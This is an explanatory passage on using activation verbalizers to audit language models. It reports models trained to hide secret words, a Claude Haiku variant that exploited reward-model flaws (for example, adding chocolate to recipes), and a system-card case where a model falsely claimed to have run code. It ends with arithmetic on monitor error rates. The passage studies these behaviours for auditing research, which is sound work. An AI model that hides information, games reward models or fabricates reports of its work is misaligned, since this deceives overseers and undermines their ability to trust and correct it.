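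Blasi Núñez and colleagues (October 2026) found something similar when they had autoencoders describe activation differences in models trained to hide a secret word. The word was easiest to recover at tokens before the user's prompt. Activations there don't depend on what the user asks, so the model can't yet be hiding the word in response to a question. Most words appeared far more often in descriptions of the model trained to hide them than in descriptions of the other models, but "book" and "song" appeared in descriptions of every model.

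The researchers also tested models that had learned to give bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. An agent used the readings to guess what the training had been for, and a grader scored its guesses from 1 to 5. The guesses averaged 3.55 with Minder and colleagues' simpler method, 3.18 with activation oracles and 2.67 with autoencoders. An agent that could only chat with the models averaged 1.80. The autoencoders' descriptions tended to begin with the genre of the text and mention the bad advice only briefly. Further training on differences helped with secret words. For Qwen, it raised the share of descriptions that named the right word from 9.2 to 35.8 percent on held-out models.

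A verbalizer's explanations can also reflect its own training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. It had learned this partly from documents about an invented Oxford study. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly scored that higher. Auditing agents with an autoencoder could discover the underlying cause without seeing the training data. But the autoencoder was built from the altered Haiku, so it had learned from the same documents and could have supplied the explanation from its own weights. The activations probably contributed something, because references to the cause clustered at the start of the assistant's turn and disappeared when the autoencoder read a later layer. An autoencoder built from the unaltered Haiku would be a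 cleaner test.

Comparing contexts can help to distinguish what a model is currently computing from what its training left behind. If "reward models like chocolate" appears only when the model is about to add chocolate, it is plausibly part of the current computation, but if it appears just as often when the model is processing a weather report, it mainly indicates what the model was trained on.

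### How developers word such findings

Anthropic now uses these readings routinely. For Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a Claude-based investigator used an autoencoder to examine transcripts that monitoring had flagged, most of them from an early version of the model. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

The card's wording is more confident in some places than in others. Its list of behaviours presents readings as plain statements about the model's mind, such as "The model thinks the environment is fake". The detailed examples are mostly more cautious, with phrases such as "the NLA explanations suggested". In one example, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and claimed that one version "wins decisively" in its own runs, although it could not run code. The NLA explanations at the tokens of that claim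 included the phrase "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

The transcript proves that the claim was false. The example's caption states that the model was aware of this, but the transcript doesn't prove that, because a verbalizer that recognised a chat without tools might infer the fabrication by itself. Auditors could give the model a working tool, let it run the simulation, and then check whether the descriptions at the same sentence still mentioned fabrication.

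Each behaviour also has a rating from 1 to 5 for how informative the reading is about the model's motivations. The rating is not the probability that the reading is correct, and the card's account of the method gives no error rate. Public descriptions can make stronger claims. Šekrst and Geld point out that Anthropic announced the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". Fluent sentences aren't necessarily more accurate than a probe's score. Denamganaï cites a similar verbalizer whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but linear probes still classified the same activations better.

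### Why successful cases don't give an error rate

The search for mistranslated training data shows what a case report can achieve. A reading suggested an explanation that the auditors might not have considered, and they confirmed it by finding the data, which the verbalizer had not influenced. After that, it no longer mattered much how often the verbalizer confabulates. Šekrst and Geld observe that auditors can get such confirmation mainly for ordinary behaviour. There may be nothing comparable to find for a hidden goal in a commercial model.

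Without a separate check, an auditor has to rely on how often such readings are right, and a collection of successes can't supply that number. It would require a count of the readings that auditors followed up and found to be wrong, and of the problems that no reading revealed. Even a known error rate might not carry over from one set of conversations to another. Suppose a reader detects 90 percent of cases in which a model is hiding something and wrongly flags 4 percent of the others. If half of the transcripts contain a real case, the share of flags that are correct is

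$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.04 \times 0.5} \approx 0.96.$$

If only one transcript in a thousand has the property the reader is meant to detect, the share of its flags that are correct falls to about 2 percent. An auditor who learned to trust the reader on transcripts that monitoring had already flagged would be wrong about nearly every flag it raised in ordinary traffic.
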